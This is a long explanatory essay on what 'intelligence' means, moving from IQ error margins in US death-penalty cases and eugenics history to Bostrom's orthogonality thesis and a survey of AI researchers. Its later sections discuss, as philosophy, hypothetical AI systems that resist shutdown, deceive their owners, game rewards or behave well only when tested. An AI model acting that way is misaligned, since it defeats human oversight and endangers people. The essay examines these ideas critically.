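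The Court left the states to work out how to apply the rule. Doctors define intellectual disability by three criteria: significantly below-average intellectual functioning, difficulty adapting to the demands of daily life, and onset before adulthood. Modern IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary) of 15. The usual cutoff for the first criterion is 70, two standard deviations below average, and about 2% of people score that low.

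Florida treated a score of 70 as a fixed limit. Freddie Lee Hall, on death row for a murder in 1978, presented a score of 71, and Florida's courts refused to consider any other evidence of disability. His teachers had repeatedly identified him as intellectually disabled, and his trial lawyer had compared his mental level to that of the lawyer's four-year-old daughter. Hall had taken nine tests over 40 years, with scores from 60 to 80, but the sentencing court had excluded the two below 70. The U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to reject the fixed limit because it left out both the test's margin of error and the other evidence experts would use.

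The margin comes from the standard error of measurement. If someone could take the same test hundreds of times without learning from it or getting tired, the scores would still vary because of lucky guesses and lapses of attention. The standard error is the typical size of this variation. Testers estimate it from the test's reliability, which is roughly how well two sets of scores from the same people correlate:

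standard error = 15 × √(1 − reliability)

With a reliability of 0.96, the standard error is 15 × 0.2, or 3 points. Suppose someone scores 72. One standard error either side gives a range of 69 to 75, and ranges of this width contain people's long-run averages about 68% of the time. Two standard errors either side give a range of 66 to 78, and ranges this wide contain the average about 95% of the time.

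A person who scores 72 could therefore have a long-run average of 70 or lower, but probably doesn't. If all averages were equally common, the chance would be about 25%. Averages just above 72 are more common than averages just below it, so the chance is closer to 15%. A court that wants disability ruled out and a court that wants it proved can reach opposite conclusions from the same score.

The standard error also measures only chance variation. If a test penalises someone for leaving school early, it will probably do so every time, and the standard error will not reflect this.

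### Five scores near the line

Joseph Clifton Smith's case was harder for the courts. Alabama sentenced him to death for a murder during a robbery in 1997. WHEE's *Supreme Court narrowly spares ‘intellectually disabled’ murderer from execution* (2026) lists his five IQ scores: 75 in 1979 and 74 in 1982, when he was a schoolboy, then 72 in 1998, 78 in 2014 and 74 in 2017. All five scores are above 70, but the error range around the 72 extends down to 69. A federal court called it a close case, considered how Smith coped with daily life, and found that he was intellectually disabled.

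When the case reached the Supreme Court, Alabama argued that courts should combine the scores, though it accepted that no single method was compulsory. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hamm v. Smith* (2026) describes several methods, which give quite different results for Smith:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Highest score | 78 |
| Average | 74.6 |
| Median (the middle score) | 74 |
| Composite, if the tests correlate at 0.8 | 72.3 |
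| Composite, if the tests correlate at 0.6 | 69.2 |
| Lowest score minus one standard error | 69 |

A composite treats the five tests as one long test. It comes out lower than the average because scoring far below 100 on five different tests is rarer than doing so on one. If there are *n* tests and every pair correlates at *r*, the formula is:

composite = 100 + (total distance from 100) / √(n + n(n − 1)r)

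Smith's scores are 25, 26, 28, 22 and 26 points below 100, for a total of −127. If *r* is 0.8, the divisor is √21, or 4.58, and the composite is 72.3. If *r* is 0.6, the composite falls below 70. None of the experts calculated a composite for Smith, so both correlations are only illustrations. But they show that the choice between respectable methods, or a different estimate of one correlation, could put him above or below 70.

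There was even disagreement about whether errors were more likely to make scores too high or too low. Justice Samuel Alito, in a dissent, argued that higher scores are usually more accurate, because anxiety, tiredness and lack of effort can only lower a score. His argument leaves out practice and outdated scoring norms, which can raise one. The American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities argued that when several scores are all far below 100, the true score may be lower still. It cited regression to the mean, but that usually implies that the true score is closer to average than an extreme measured score. The composite score supports its conclusion better.

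Alito had a stronger argument when he objected to relying on the bottom of the range around the lowest score. He imagined a pupil who takes twelve tests, scores 100 or in the 90s on ten of them, and scores 71 once. Nobody would conclude from the 71 that the pupil is intellectually disabled. An appeals court had seemed to apply such a rule to Smith in 2023, but later said it had considered all the evidence together.

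On 21 May 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding how to treat several IQ scores, a question that remains unresolved (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Associated Press' *Supreme Court dismisses Alabama’s bid to execute inmate with borderline intellectual disability* (2026) reports that the justices divided five to four. The dismissal left the ruling in Smith's favour in place, so Alabama can't execute him. Totenberg's *Supreme Court declines to hear Texas man's intellectual disability case* (2026) reports that a month later the Court refused to hear the case of Victor Saldaño, whom Texas will probably execute even though experts for both sides found him ineligible for execution.

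### Coping with everyday tasks

An IQ test takes place in a quiet room, with clear instructions and one problem at a time. Daily life requires a person to notice problems, remember them while doing other things, and cope when other people are confusing or dishonest. Clinicians therefore also assess adaptive functioning, which is how well someone handles everyday demands such as talking to people, managing money and looking after themselves. According to the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, someone with an IQ above 70 may cope no better than people with lower scores.

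This evidence can be as disputed as the scores. The Associated Press reports that, at the time of his crime, Smith did maths at kindergarten level and read at fourth-grade level. Justice Clarence Thomas pointed to a later test that put Smith's reading at eleventh-grade level. Someone who has spent half his life on death row can't show how he would manage rent or groceries, so experts have to rely on school records and relatives' memories.

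Adaptive functioning is itself a kind of success at many different tasks, so assessing it is consistent with the success definition. Clinicians who assess it are refusing to treat one short list of tasks as representative of the rest. In 2014 the U.S. Supreme Court said that intellectual disability "is a condition, not a number".

Alito objected that the lower courts had used Smith's trouble with groceries and bank accounts to lower their estimate of his IQ. He said there is no "real" IQ, because the scale is a mathematical construct. A person's "true" IQ is the average score over many imagined repetitions of the test. If IQ is defined this way, he was right that a court should not adjust the number because a man has no bank account. But Alabama's legal standard refers to "significantly subaverage intellectual functioning". If the score is only an indicator of this, everyday behaviour is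 also relevant evidence. Alito's disagreement with Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who defended the lower courts, was partly about whether the score defines the condition or helps to detect it.

### A word that ranks people

Goddard, the Virginia officials and the Florida courts all called a person's total score on a set of tasks "intelligence" and treated it as enough to decide what the state could do to that person. The ethical objection is that calling the score "intelligence" makes it easy to use this way. People already use "intelligent" to rank one another, so a score with that name looks like a judgment of the person as well as a record of what they did. Researchers who define intelligence as success on their tasks should therefore expect others to read moral conclusions into the results.

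Mother Jones' *Supreme Court leaves rulings on executing the intellectually disabled in place* (2026) quotes the disability advocate Dom Kelly, who says capital punishment keeps the eugenics movement alive. The comparison is loose, since *Atkins* protects people with low scores from execution, while Virginia's law allowed the state to sterilize them. But in both periods officials used test scores to help decide what the state could do to someone's body.

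The objection treats intelligence as a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023), in *Making Intelligence*, give the example of "open-minded", which describes how someone tends to respond to new evidence and praises them for it. Some philosophers think we can separate the two parts of a thick concept and keep only the description. Others think the evaluation helps determine what the description applies to. For example, someone who saw no value in courage might not know which dangerous acts to call brave and which reckless, since that depends partly on whether the goal was worth the danger.

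Intelligence seems to fit the second view at least in part. Anyone can count the puzzles a person solved without admiring people who solve puzzles. But deciding whether comforting a friend or finding water in a desert should count toward intelligence requires a view about which abilities matter.

Cave traces the praise implied by the word "intelligence" back to arguments about who should rule. Plato wanted philosophers to govern, a radical proposal at the time. His pupil Aristotle defended the existing order, arguing that people who lacked reason were natural slaves and that men had more reason than women. For most of the next two thousand years, European rulers relied more on birth or divine right to justify their power. Arguments from mental superiority became more popular from the seventeenth century, when Europeans wanted to justify taking other people's land and enslaving them. In the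 nineteenth century, some scientists measured skulls to try to prove that white people were more intelligent, and Francis Galton invented the word "eugenics" for the selective breeding of people. According to Cave, the word "intelligence" came into widespread use along with this movement.

The associations may still affect people. Cave cites a 2015 study by Sarah-Jane Leslie and colleagues, who found that academic fields whose members consider brilliance essential have fewer women and African Americans. This correlation is consistent with the worry that talk of brilliance keeps people out, but doesn't establish it.

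Cave doesn't claim that this history refutes the science of intelligence testing, and he doesn't want to abandon the word "intelligence". He is right, because the people who used intelligence to justify conquest could have been wrong about who was intelligent, about what intelligence entitles anyone to, or both. Their misuse of the word shows that it is dangerous in political arguments, but not that intelligence is something other than success at many tasks.

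### How values enter a test

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li build on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, whose argument applies more directly to the definition. Psychologists disagree, both across and within cultures, about which abilities belong to intelligence. Anderson argues that this is because people draw the boundary partly according to what they value. Even if there are neutral facts about who can do what, nobody can collect them all, so researchers have to decide which are significant enough to pursue, and that decision depends on their interests and values. Binet and Simon, for example, chose tasks that would pick out struggling pupils because they cared about schooling.

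Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li think values enter tests of people and of AI systems in three places, one of which is the choice of tasks. SuperGLUE, a set of language tests for AI, averages a model's results on eight tasks to track its general understanding of language. Another set, HELM, also tests whether models can detect toxic language, and its team stated that they chose tasks for their importance to society. Both teams had to leave out most of what people do with language, but only HELM's team made its values easy to see and dispute.

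Values also affect what counts as evidence that a test is valid. Supporters of IQ tests often point out that scores predict success at school and work. People accept this as evidence for the tests because they care about school and work. A psychologist who cared more about raising children well might want scores to predict other things, and might keep different questions on the test.

A court can wrongly execute someone who is intellectually disabled or wrongly spare someone who is not. How much doubt it should tolerate depends on which mistake is worse, and the standard error doesn't measure that. Philosophers call this reasoning the argument from inductive risk. It applies much more clearly to decisions based on a score than to the score itself.

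Third, tests and practices reinforce each other. If a school gives less help to children with low scores, those children learn less and score low again, which makes the first test look like an accurate prediction. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li see a similar loop in AI research. Popular tests favour neural networks, so neural networks attract money and programmers, and then do even better on the tests. Nobody knows how well other kinds of program would do with the same investment.

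The choice of tasks is a problem for the success definition itself, since nobody has found a list of tasks or a set of weights that doesn't depend on a judgment about what matters. Supporters can keep the definition if they stop presenting it as free of values. The standard of validity is a problem for the claim that a particular test measures what the definition describes, and the loop is a problem for explanations of the scores. A neglected child may really succeed at fewer tasks, as the low score indicates, but it is a mistake to conclude that low ability explains why the child received so little help.

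### Replacing the word with *g*

The psychologists Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham (2019) accept that definitions of intelligence vary between cultures. They propose studying *g* instead, because its boundaries come from correlations between test scores and not from anyone's idea of a clever person. To see whether *g* appears outside the West, they reanalysed 97 sets of test results from 31 non-Western countries. The initial analysis produced a single factor in 71 of them. In 23 of the other 26, it produced several factors that shared one general factor.

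This is good evidence that mental tests correlate positively outside Western countries too. The result could have come out differently, so the psychologists' own values can't fully explain it. But people still chose the tests in each country, and a common statistical pattern doesn't establish a common cause, as Thomson showed with his dice.

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that *g* covers only the most general level of ability. Researchers also study narrower families of abilities, such as working memory, and still disagree about how many families there are and where each one ends. The correlations also don't show why *g* deserves attention. People usually justify that attention by pointing to school, work and health, which again depends on values.

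A new name would do little to address the history either. If Virginia had passed a law to sterilise people with low *g*, it would have been just as wrong. A different word might weaken the habit of reading a score as praise or blame, but "IQ" also began as a technical term and soon acquired the same associations.

### True measurements and chosen tasks

A measurement chosen because of people's values can still be accurate. Cities test drinking water for lead because they care about people's health, but the amount of lead in a glass doesn't depend on what anyone values. Similarly, Binet and Simon's reasons for choosing a task don't change whether a child completed it. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li themselves allow for a limited kind of neutrality in science.

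The comparison with lead works best for results on single tasks. A total also depends on how the tester weights the tasks, though it can still be correct once the tester states those weights. Calling the total "intelligence" adds a claim that these tasks and weights capture what people mean by the word, or what they should mean by it. Someone can dispute that claim without questioning any answer on the test, so Terman could have added up his results correctly and still been wrong about what they showed.

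The values behind a test therefore don't make its scores false, but they do give testers a reason to explain which tasks they chose and why. A school or court can then judge whether tasks chosen for one purpose suit another.

### Ability and rights

Even a perfect measure of intelligence would not settle what anyone owes to people with low scores. Thomas Jefferson made this point about Black people in a letter of 1809, writing that "whatever be their degree of talent it is no measure of their rights". He added that Isaac Newton's superior understanding had not made him lord over other people or their property. Jefferson violated this principle by enslaving more than 600 people during his life, which is a reason to condemn his conduct but doesn't weaken his argument.

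The philosopher Peter Singer used Jefferson's letter in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Singer argues that equality is a principle about how to treat people, not a claim that they have equal abilities. If it were a claim about abilities, every new finding of a difference could threaten it. He holds that equal interests deserve equal consideration, and that a person with a lower IQ has no less interest in avoiding pain.

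However, Singer holds that self-awareness and the desire to go on living affect how wrong it is to kill someone, a view that many disability advocates strongly reject. His principle therefore rules out Goddard's contempt for people with low scores, but it doesn't guarantee everyone the same protection. Jefferson's principle goes further because it makes no exceptions based on talent.

*Buck v. Bell* and *Atkins* both draw a moral conclusion from a lack of ability, but they rely on different premises. Holmes assumed that people with low ability were a burden and that the state could stop them from having children. The judges in *Atkins* assumed that people are less to blame when they find it harder to understand consequences and control their impulses. Most people accept something similar about children, and this premise doesn't imply that anyone's life is worth less.

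Thomas disagrees, arguing in *Hamm v. Smith* that *Atkins* degrades people with mild intellectual disabilities by treating them like infants who could not have known better. The objection would be serious if *Atkins* excused them altogether, but states may still try, convict and imprison them for life.

The success definition includes neither Holmes's premise nor the one in *Atkins*. It can help establish what a person can do, which is relevant to blame and to decisions about schooling or support. The eugenicists needed a separate moral argument to reach their conclusion about worth and rights, and the wrongs of sterilisation count against that argument, not against defining intelligence as success.

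## The capable agent with a worthless goal

High ability doesn't guarantee good aims. Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gives the example of an artificial intelligence whose only fundamental goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. If this machine were better than any person at science, business and persuasion, and used all these skills to get more paperclips, it might eventually turn the whole world, including the people, into paperclips.

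Under the success definition, the machine is extremely intelligent because it can succeed at almost any task, though many people object that nothing so single-minded could be intelligent. Whether the goal is worth achieving doesn't affect the result. Legg and Hutter's formula is a partial exception, because it counts the rewards an agent actually collects, and a machine that ignored every reward except paperclips would score badly. But the machine could earn the other rewards, and would do so if that got it more paperclips.

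### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom generalises the example into his orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, rather than as a step towards something else (an instrumental goal). "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph. Bostrom thinks that on a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, nearly every point represents a possible agent.

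His main argument follows from what he means by intelligence, which is roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A search for the best plan works the same way whatever the plan is for. A program that finds the fastest route through a city can find it for an ambulance or a getaway car, and making it better at this won't make it prefer the ambulance.

Bostrom thinks people resist this conclusion because all the minds they know evolved and want similar things, such as food, safety and a good reputation. An artificial mind need not care about any of these. He adds that it would be easier to build a machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on a beach than one with human values.

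He allows for some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about which agents are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accepts the thesis as an answer to anyone who thinks AI is guaranteed to behave morally, but objects that people then treat hostile AI as likely, which needs a separate argument.

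Leonard Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, finds some evidence in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to collect as much reward as possible and its developers decide what earns the reward. The same methods can make a program excellent at earning almost any reward, however silly. Some game-playing programs have learned to go round in circles indefinitely because this earned more points than playing properly. Dung admits that nobody knows whether developers could produce the much wider abilities of a superintelligence using any reward they chose.

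### Müller and Cannon's objection

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to the use of the thesis in an argument that AI could wipe out humanity. They set out the argument like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

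Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise needs general intelligence. Bostrom himself describes a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms people in virtually all domains of interest. People can reflect on their goals and give up bad ones, so a superintelligence should be able to as well. The second premise needs only instrumental intelligence, meaning skill at reaching whatever goals the agent already has. If the premises concern different kinds of intelligence, the conclusion doesn't follow.

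Müller and Cannon then try using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. With general intelligence, the second premise becomes doubtful, because an agent that can reflect on its goals might reject the bad ones. With instrumental intelligence, the first premise becomes doubtful. An unbeatable chess program is no threat to anyone, since it has no information about the world outside the board. To become dangerous, it would have to reason about more than the game and realise, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. But they argue that a machine capable of this should also be able to ask whether winning at chess matters.

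Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with a vastly improved program for the board game Go. People who warn about AI suppose that such a program could work out that killing everyone would improve its chances of winning, but they also seem to suppose that it could never realise that some things are more important than winning. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to allow the program the first thought but not the second.

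Müller and Cannon also compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier who follows orders, and general intelligence to a commander who may decide to lose a battle to win the war. This comparison supports Bostrom's position more than theirs, because the commander gives up one instrumental goal for a larger goal that she never questions, and a paperclip machine could do the same. To support their position, the comparison would need a commander who asks whether the war is worth fighting.

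### Would the machine change its goal?

Olle Häggström's reply to Müller and Cannon, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), argues that the machine could consider whether paperclips matter and still carry on making them. Suppose it thinks about protecting ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for deciding which goal is better, and its only standard is the number of paperclips. The goal that would lead to more paperclips is nearly always the one it already has.

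In unusual cases, though, an agent would change its goal. Häggström imagines that a more powerful machine captures the paperclip maker and orders it to adopt the goal of protecting ecosystems. If it refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip within reach. If it obeys, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips the size of a Swedish mountain. The paperclip maker would then change its goal, because doing so produces more paperclips.

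*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that cases like this count against a strong version of the thesis, on which almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal in any environment. They don't count against a weak version, which requires only that almost every such combination is possible in some environment. Such cases don't support Müller and Cannon, because the machine never concludes that paperclips are worthless.

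Häggström also answers the complaint about the Go program's thoughts by distinguishing being able to consider a claim from coming to accept it. An intelligent person can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but is less likely than a fool to believe it. The Go program can likewise consider whether killing everyone has "negative utility", other things being equal. If utility means Go victories, the claim is false. If it means pleasure minus suffering, the program can agree that killing everyone would reduce it and still not care.

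Dung makes a similar point by separating moral reasoning from moral motivation. Bostrom's thesis allows for a superintelligence that is good at ethics. It might write excellent papers about what people ought to do and have no desire to do any of it.

Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that people do revise their goals and act on the new ones. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives such as hunger, which we don't revise. This is unconvincing, because hunger strikers refuse food for a cause. Häggström suggests that people try out different goals because they don't know clearly what they want, whereas the paperclip machine does. That is a better answer, but it limits his argument to machines that know what they want. He admits that people may not have final goals at all, and an AI whose goals were equally unsettled might change them as people do.

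### Is the shift in meaning real?

Bostrom describes intelligence in two ways, and Müller and Cannon are right to ask whether the two descriptions match. *Arguing orthogonality, published form* defends the orthogonality thesis but grants that the word "intelligence" has too many connotations, and suggests "efficiency" or "instrumental rationality" instead.

However, the success definition gives "intelligence" a single meaning that works in both premises. An agent that could achieve goals in a wide range of environments would understand people, money and power stations well enough to be very hard to control. Its success wouldn't depend on which goals it had. It would also be able to think about goals, because many tasks, such as advising someone on a career, require this. But the definition doesn't require a tendency to adopt better goals after reflecting on them.

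The argument therefore doesn't have to shift between two meanings, although careless versions of it may. Müller and Cannon's objection succeeds only if reflection would lead a sufficiently capable agent to better goals. Häggström can't rule this out just by describing the paperclip machine, because his description assumes that a superintelligent machine could keep such a goal, which is part of what he is trying to show. He acknowledges that his reasoning is somewhat circular.

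### Can reason find a goal mistaken?

David Hume held in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that beliefs can't make anyone act without a desire. Reason can still correct a desire that depends on a mistake. If you want to drink from a glass because you think it holds water, learning that it holds poison will change your mind. But Hume thought reason had nothing to correct in a desire that didn't depend on a false belief. He wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. On this view, the paperclip machine could know every fact and still have no reason to stop making paperclips.

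Immanuel Kant thought that reason also limits what we may aim at. One of his examples is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, though he doesn't intend to. If everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises, so the man can't consistently want everyone to follow his rule. A follower of Kant could say that the paperclip machine makes a similar mistake by treating its own goal as important and everyone else's as worthless, with no reason for the difference. A follower of Hume would answer that the machine can pursue its goal without thinking the goal is important.

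Derek Parfit made Hume's view harder to accept by imagining a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except for those on Tuesdays. When planning ahead, the man would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. He has no false beliefs, but Parfit considered his preference irrational, and many people would agree.

Bostrom replies that the orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on whether Parfit is right. The man could be brilliant at arranging his life around his odd preference, and that skill is all Bostrom means by intelligence. Similarly, even if there are moral facts that any fully rational agent would grasp and obey, a machine could lack the ability to grasp them and still be powerful enough to do great harm. Hume's view would support the thesis, but the thesis could be true without it.

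According to Häggström, intelligence would guarantee moral behaviour only if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them made the agent act on them. Philosophers call the first claim moral realism and call a version of the third moral internalism. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower.

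Dung also argues that internalism offers little protection, because it is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgment. If a machine declared that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, internalists could conclude that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong. People might not be safe from a machine that did obey moral truths, either. Häggström recalls Bostrom's example in which pleasure is all that matters morally, so a perfectly moral machine might replace human beings with matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible.

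Intelligence and goodness might still tend to go together, even if neither guarantees the other. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation is closely connected with learning to respond to its other features. In a summary of his article, Dung also cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists and intellectuals supported Nazi Germany. But evidence about people may not apply to machines, because people share emotions and spend years growing up among other people.

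The success definition leaves open whether highly successful agents are also good. If Kant was right, they may turn out to be, and that would be an important discovery about intelligence.

### Intelligence and rationality

The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West think that intelligence tests leave out an important part of good thinking. In *What intelligence tests miss* (2014), they define rationality as acting in the best way to reach one's goals and holding beliefs that fit the evidence. They argue that common IQ tests assess neither directly.

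One of their examples is a virus that infects 1 person in 1,000. The test always detects the virus, but also gives a positive result for 5% of people who don't have it. If a randomly chosen person tests positive, how likely is it that they have the virus? The most common answer is 95%. But among 1,000 people, about 50 healthy ones will test positive along with the one who is infected, so the correct answer is about 2%. People who answer 95% have ignored how rare the virus is, a mistake psychologists call base-rate neglect.

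*On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) reports seven studies that compared students' thinking biases with their cognitive ability, measured mainly by SAT scores. Many classic biases were unrelated to ability, including the framing effect, in which people choose differently when the same outcome is described as lives saved or lives lost.

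In many of the experiments, each student saw only one version of a problem. The researchers measured a bias by comparing the answers of students who saw different versions, then checked whether the difference was smaller among students with higher scores. This matters because a clever student who sees both versions may notice that they are equivalent and answer consistently, whereas a student who sees only one has no cue to be careful.

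Ability did help with some problems. In a further experiment, students with higher scores were better at avoiding mistakes such as preferring 8 chances in 100 to 1 chance in 10 because 8 is the bigger number. In two earlier experiments with over 900 subjects, reported in *Who uses base rates and P(D/~H)?*, Stanovich and West (1998) found that subjects who recognised that P(D/~H) was relevant and used it correctly scored higher on tests of cognitive ability. P(D/~H) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is false, such as the 5% in the virus problem.

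Stanovich and West put the correlations for a range of reasoning tasks at roughly 0.20 to 0.35, which account for 4% to 12% of the variance. The correlation was close to zero for myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence in favour of one's existing beliefs. When the researchers compared students' opinions on 15 policy questions, the abler half didn't show less of this bias on any of them.

Most of these results come from university students, whose abilities vary less than the general population's, and this lowers correlations. Answers to one or two trick questions are also an unreliable measure of rationality. Stanovich and West say that even after correcting for both problems, the correlations leave room for large discrepancies. Their results are good evidence that a high IQ doesn't protect people from many errors, but not that intelligence and rationality are unrelated.

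These findings count against treating IQ as a measure of general success, but they give much less support to the objection to the paperclip machine. Stanovich and West judge a person's choices by that person's own goals, and *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne et al., 2021) also focuses on this instrumental kind of rationality. By that standard, the paperclip machine could be perfectly rational. What Stanovich calls rationality is very close to what Bostrom calls intelligence, and both are part of the ability to reach goals, as Legg and Hutter define it.

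### Wisdom, the common good and compassion

Other psychologists study wisdom, which seems more likely to exclude an agent that makes paperclips. In *A route to well-being* (2013), Igor Grossmann and colleagues asked a random sample of American adults to discuss stories about social conflicts and say how they might develop. Raters scored the answers for wise reasoning, such as considering other people's points of view, admitting the limits of one's knowledge and looking for a compromise. The participants also took standard intelligence tests.

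People who reasoned more wisely were more satisfied with their lives, had better relationships and lived longer, even after the researchers accounted for verbal ability, personality and social class. Intelligence scores were not associated with well-being. An earlier study by Grossmann's group found that older people reasoned more wisely about such conflicts than younger people, even though the kind of intelligence used on unfamiliar problems declines with age.

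The study can't show that wise reasoning causes happiness, because happy people may find it easier to be fair to both sides in a dispute. It measured how well people talked about other people's conflicts, and a con artist could use the skill of seeing both sides to choose a lie that would work. A supporter of the success definition could therefore add Grossmann's stories to the list of tasks without saying anything about whether an agent's goals are good.

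Robert Sternberg, who added wisdom to the analytical, creative and practical parts of his theory of intelligence, thinks a definition of intelligence should take goals into account. In *Adaptive Intelligence* (2021), he points out that average IQ scores rose by about 30 points during the twentieth century, while people kept polluting the planet and warming its climate. He argues that if intelligence is the ability to adapt to one's environment, people who ruin their environment show little intelligence. His alternative definition includes using one's abilities for a common good, which means balancing one's own interests against other people's and the short term against the long term.

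The success definition can explain part of Sternberg's example. People who make their own world harder to live in are failing at goals they have, even if they score well on puzzles. Sternberg's appeal to the common good matters when someone gains by harming others. A factory owner who poisons a river downstream of his own house may achieve everything he wants, and Sternberg can still say that his intelligence lacks something. To do so, Sternberg has to decide what the common good is, and people disagree about that at least as much as about intelligence.

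City News Service's *Who Defines Reality* summarises a related suggestion that the philosopher Bai Tongdong made at a 2026 discussion in Shanghai. Bai points out that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, never decided that Go was worth playing. He thinks human intelligence involves more than doing well at objectives set by someone else. In place of Turing's test, he proposes something like a "Mencian test", named after the Confucian philosopher Mencius, which would look for compassion and responsiveness to others. But he also asks whether an AI that recognised suffering and gave the perfect compassionate response would have moral intelligence or only simulate it.

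In his best-known example, Mencius said that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and pity, and not because they hoped to win favour with the child's parents. Mencius cares about the motive as well as the rescue. A machine might also save the child, but do it so that people would trust it with more steel for paperclips. Researchers could vary the conditions, as Pfungst did with Clever Hans, to see whether the machine still helps when it has nothing to gain. If it did, that would be better evidence of compassion than one kind reply, though a machine that suspected a test might behave well every time.

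### The cost of including goodness

Sternberg and Bai could both deny that the paperclip machine is fully intelligent, but it would be no less dangerous. It could still design factories, deceive its owners and stop people from switching it off. If intelligence includes goodness, no agent can be both highly intelligent and thoroughly bad, so we need another word for the abilities that make this machine a threat. We need that word for human criminals too. Detectives hunting a fraudster need to know how well he plans, and calling him unintelligent because he cheats pensioners doesn't help them.

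Sternberg could reply that we should call the fraudster capable and keep "intelligent" for people who use their abilities well. This would be reasonable for a school deciding what to encourage in its pupils. However, Bostrom could then replace "intelligence" with "capability" throughout his argument without weakening it. The new definition would make it trivially true that intelligent agents are good, but we would still need to find out whether very capable ones will be.

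Leaving goodness out of the definition also has a drawback, because people tend to assume that an intelligent agent is good. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Simon Myers and Jim Everett (2026) report nine studies with 3,895 participants. In one of them, 695 people in Britain read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. Those told that experts had rated the agent's intelligence as extremely high expected it to be more moral than did those told that its intelligence was very low.

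Participants might have been using a broad idea of intelligence that includes good judgment. In a later study, Myers and Everett therefore told 353 people to think only of the agent's ability to achieve whatever goal it was working towards, which is almost exactly Bostrom's definition. People still expected the more intelligent agent to understand morality better and to care more about helping others and avoiding harm. It is reasonable to expect better moral understanding, but if the orthogonality thesis is right, greater intelligence does not guarantee that an agent will care more about helping others or avoiding harm.

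Myers and Everett acknowledge that more capable AI systems currently tend to match human moral views more closely. They attribute this largely to safety training, which developers could reduce or leave out. Someone who trusts a system because it is intelligent may therefore be right about today's systems for the wrong reason, and would have no warning if a company released an equally capable system without that training.

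## How researchers use and avoid the word

Myers and Everett's participants expected intelligent agents to be morally good even after reading a definition with no moral content. Researchers have more practice at separating description from praise, but most papers on language models don't define intelligence. In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) asked researchers what they mean by the word.

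### A survey of 303 researchers

Between November 2024 and January 2025, Højer and colleagues received 303 complete survey responses through mailing lists and social media. The largest groups came from language processing, machine learning, neuroscience and computational linguistics. Most respondents were academics or students, and most worked in north-western Europe or North America.

Højer and colleagues took ten criteria from Legg and Hutter's collection of definitions and from other literature. They asked respondents which criteria mattered to their own use of "intelligence" and which ones current language models lacked.

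| Criterion | Relevant to intelligence | Lacking in current models |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability | 83% | 55% |
| Reasoning | 83% | 59% |
| Acquiring knowledge | 79% | 44% |
| Problem solving | 74% | 32% |
| Planning | 70% | 58% |
| Perception | 63% | 47% |
| Achieving goals | 55% | 32% |
| Interacting with an environment | 45% | 43% |
| Having a body | 23% | 53% |

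The survey described generalisation as handling new types of data and situations, and adaptability as making sense of new environments or handling novel tasks. Most respondents therefore accept the breadth part of the success definition. Only 55% chose the other part, achieving goals, but the survey described this as meeting defined objectives and optimising for specific tasks, which may have made people think of a chess program.

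Only 29% of respondents agreed that current systems based on language models are intelligent, and about 40% thought future systems using similar technology would be. More respondents called ants intelligent than called chatbots like ChatGPT intelligent, and fewer still called amoebas intelligent. Respondents were giving opinions about the models of late 2024, so they were not judging Huang's claim about GPT-6 Astra.

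Of the survey's respondents, 16.2% said that creating intelligent technology was one of their research goals, compared with 72.5% who wanted to add to scientific knowledge and 58.1% who wanted to make something useful. Those who wanted to create intelligence were more likely to call current systems intelligent. Working towards a goal may make people judge progress more generously, or people who already think the goal is close may be the ones who pursue it. A survey taken once can't distinguish between these explanations.

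The survey also had no questions about moral motives, so it provides little evidence about them. Researchers who study how technology and society interact were more likely than others to strongly disagree that current systems are intelligent. They may dislike the praise implied by the word "intelligent", or they may have seen more of the systems' failures.

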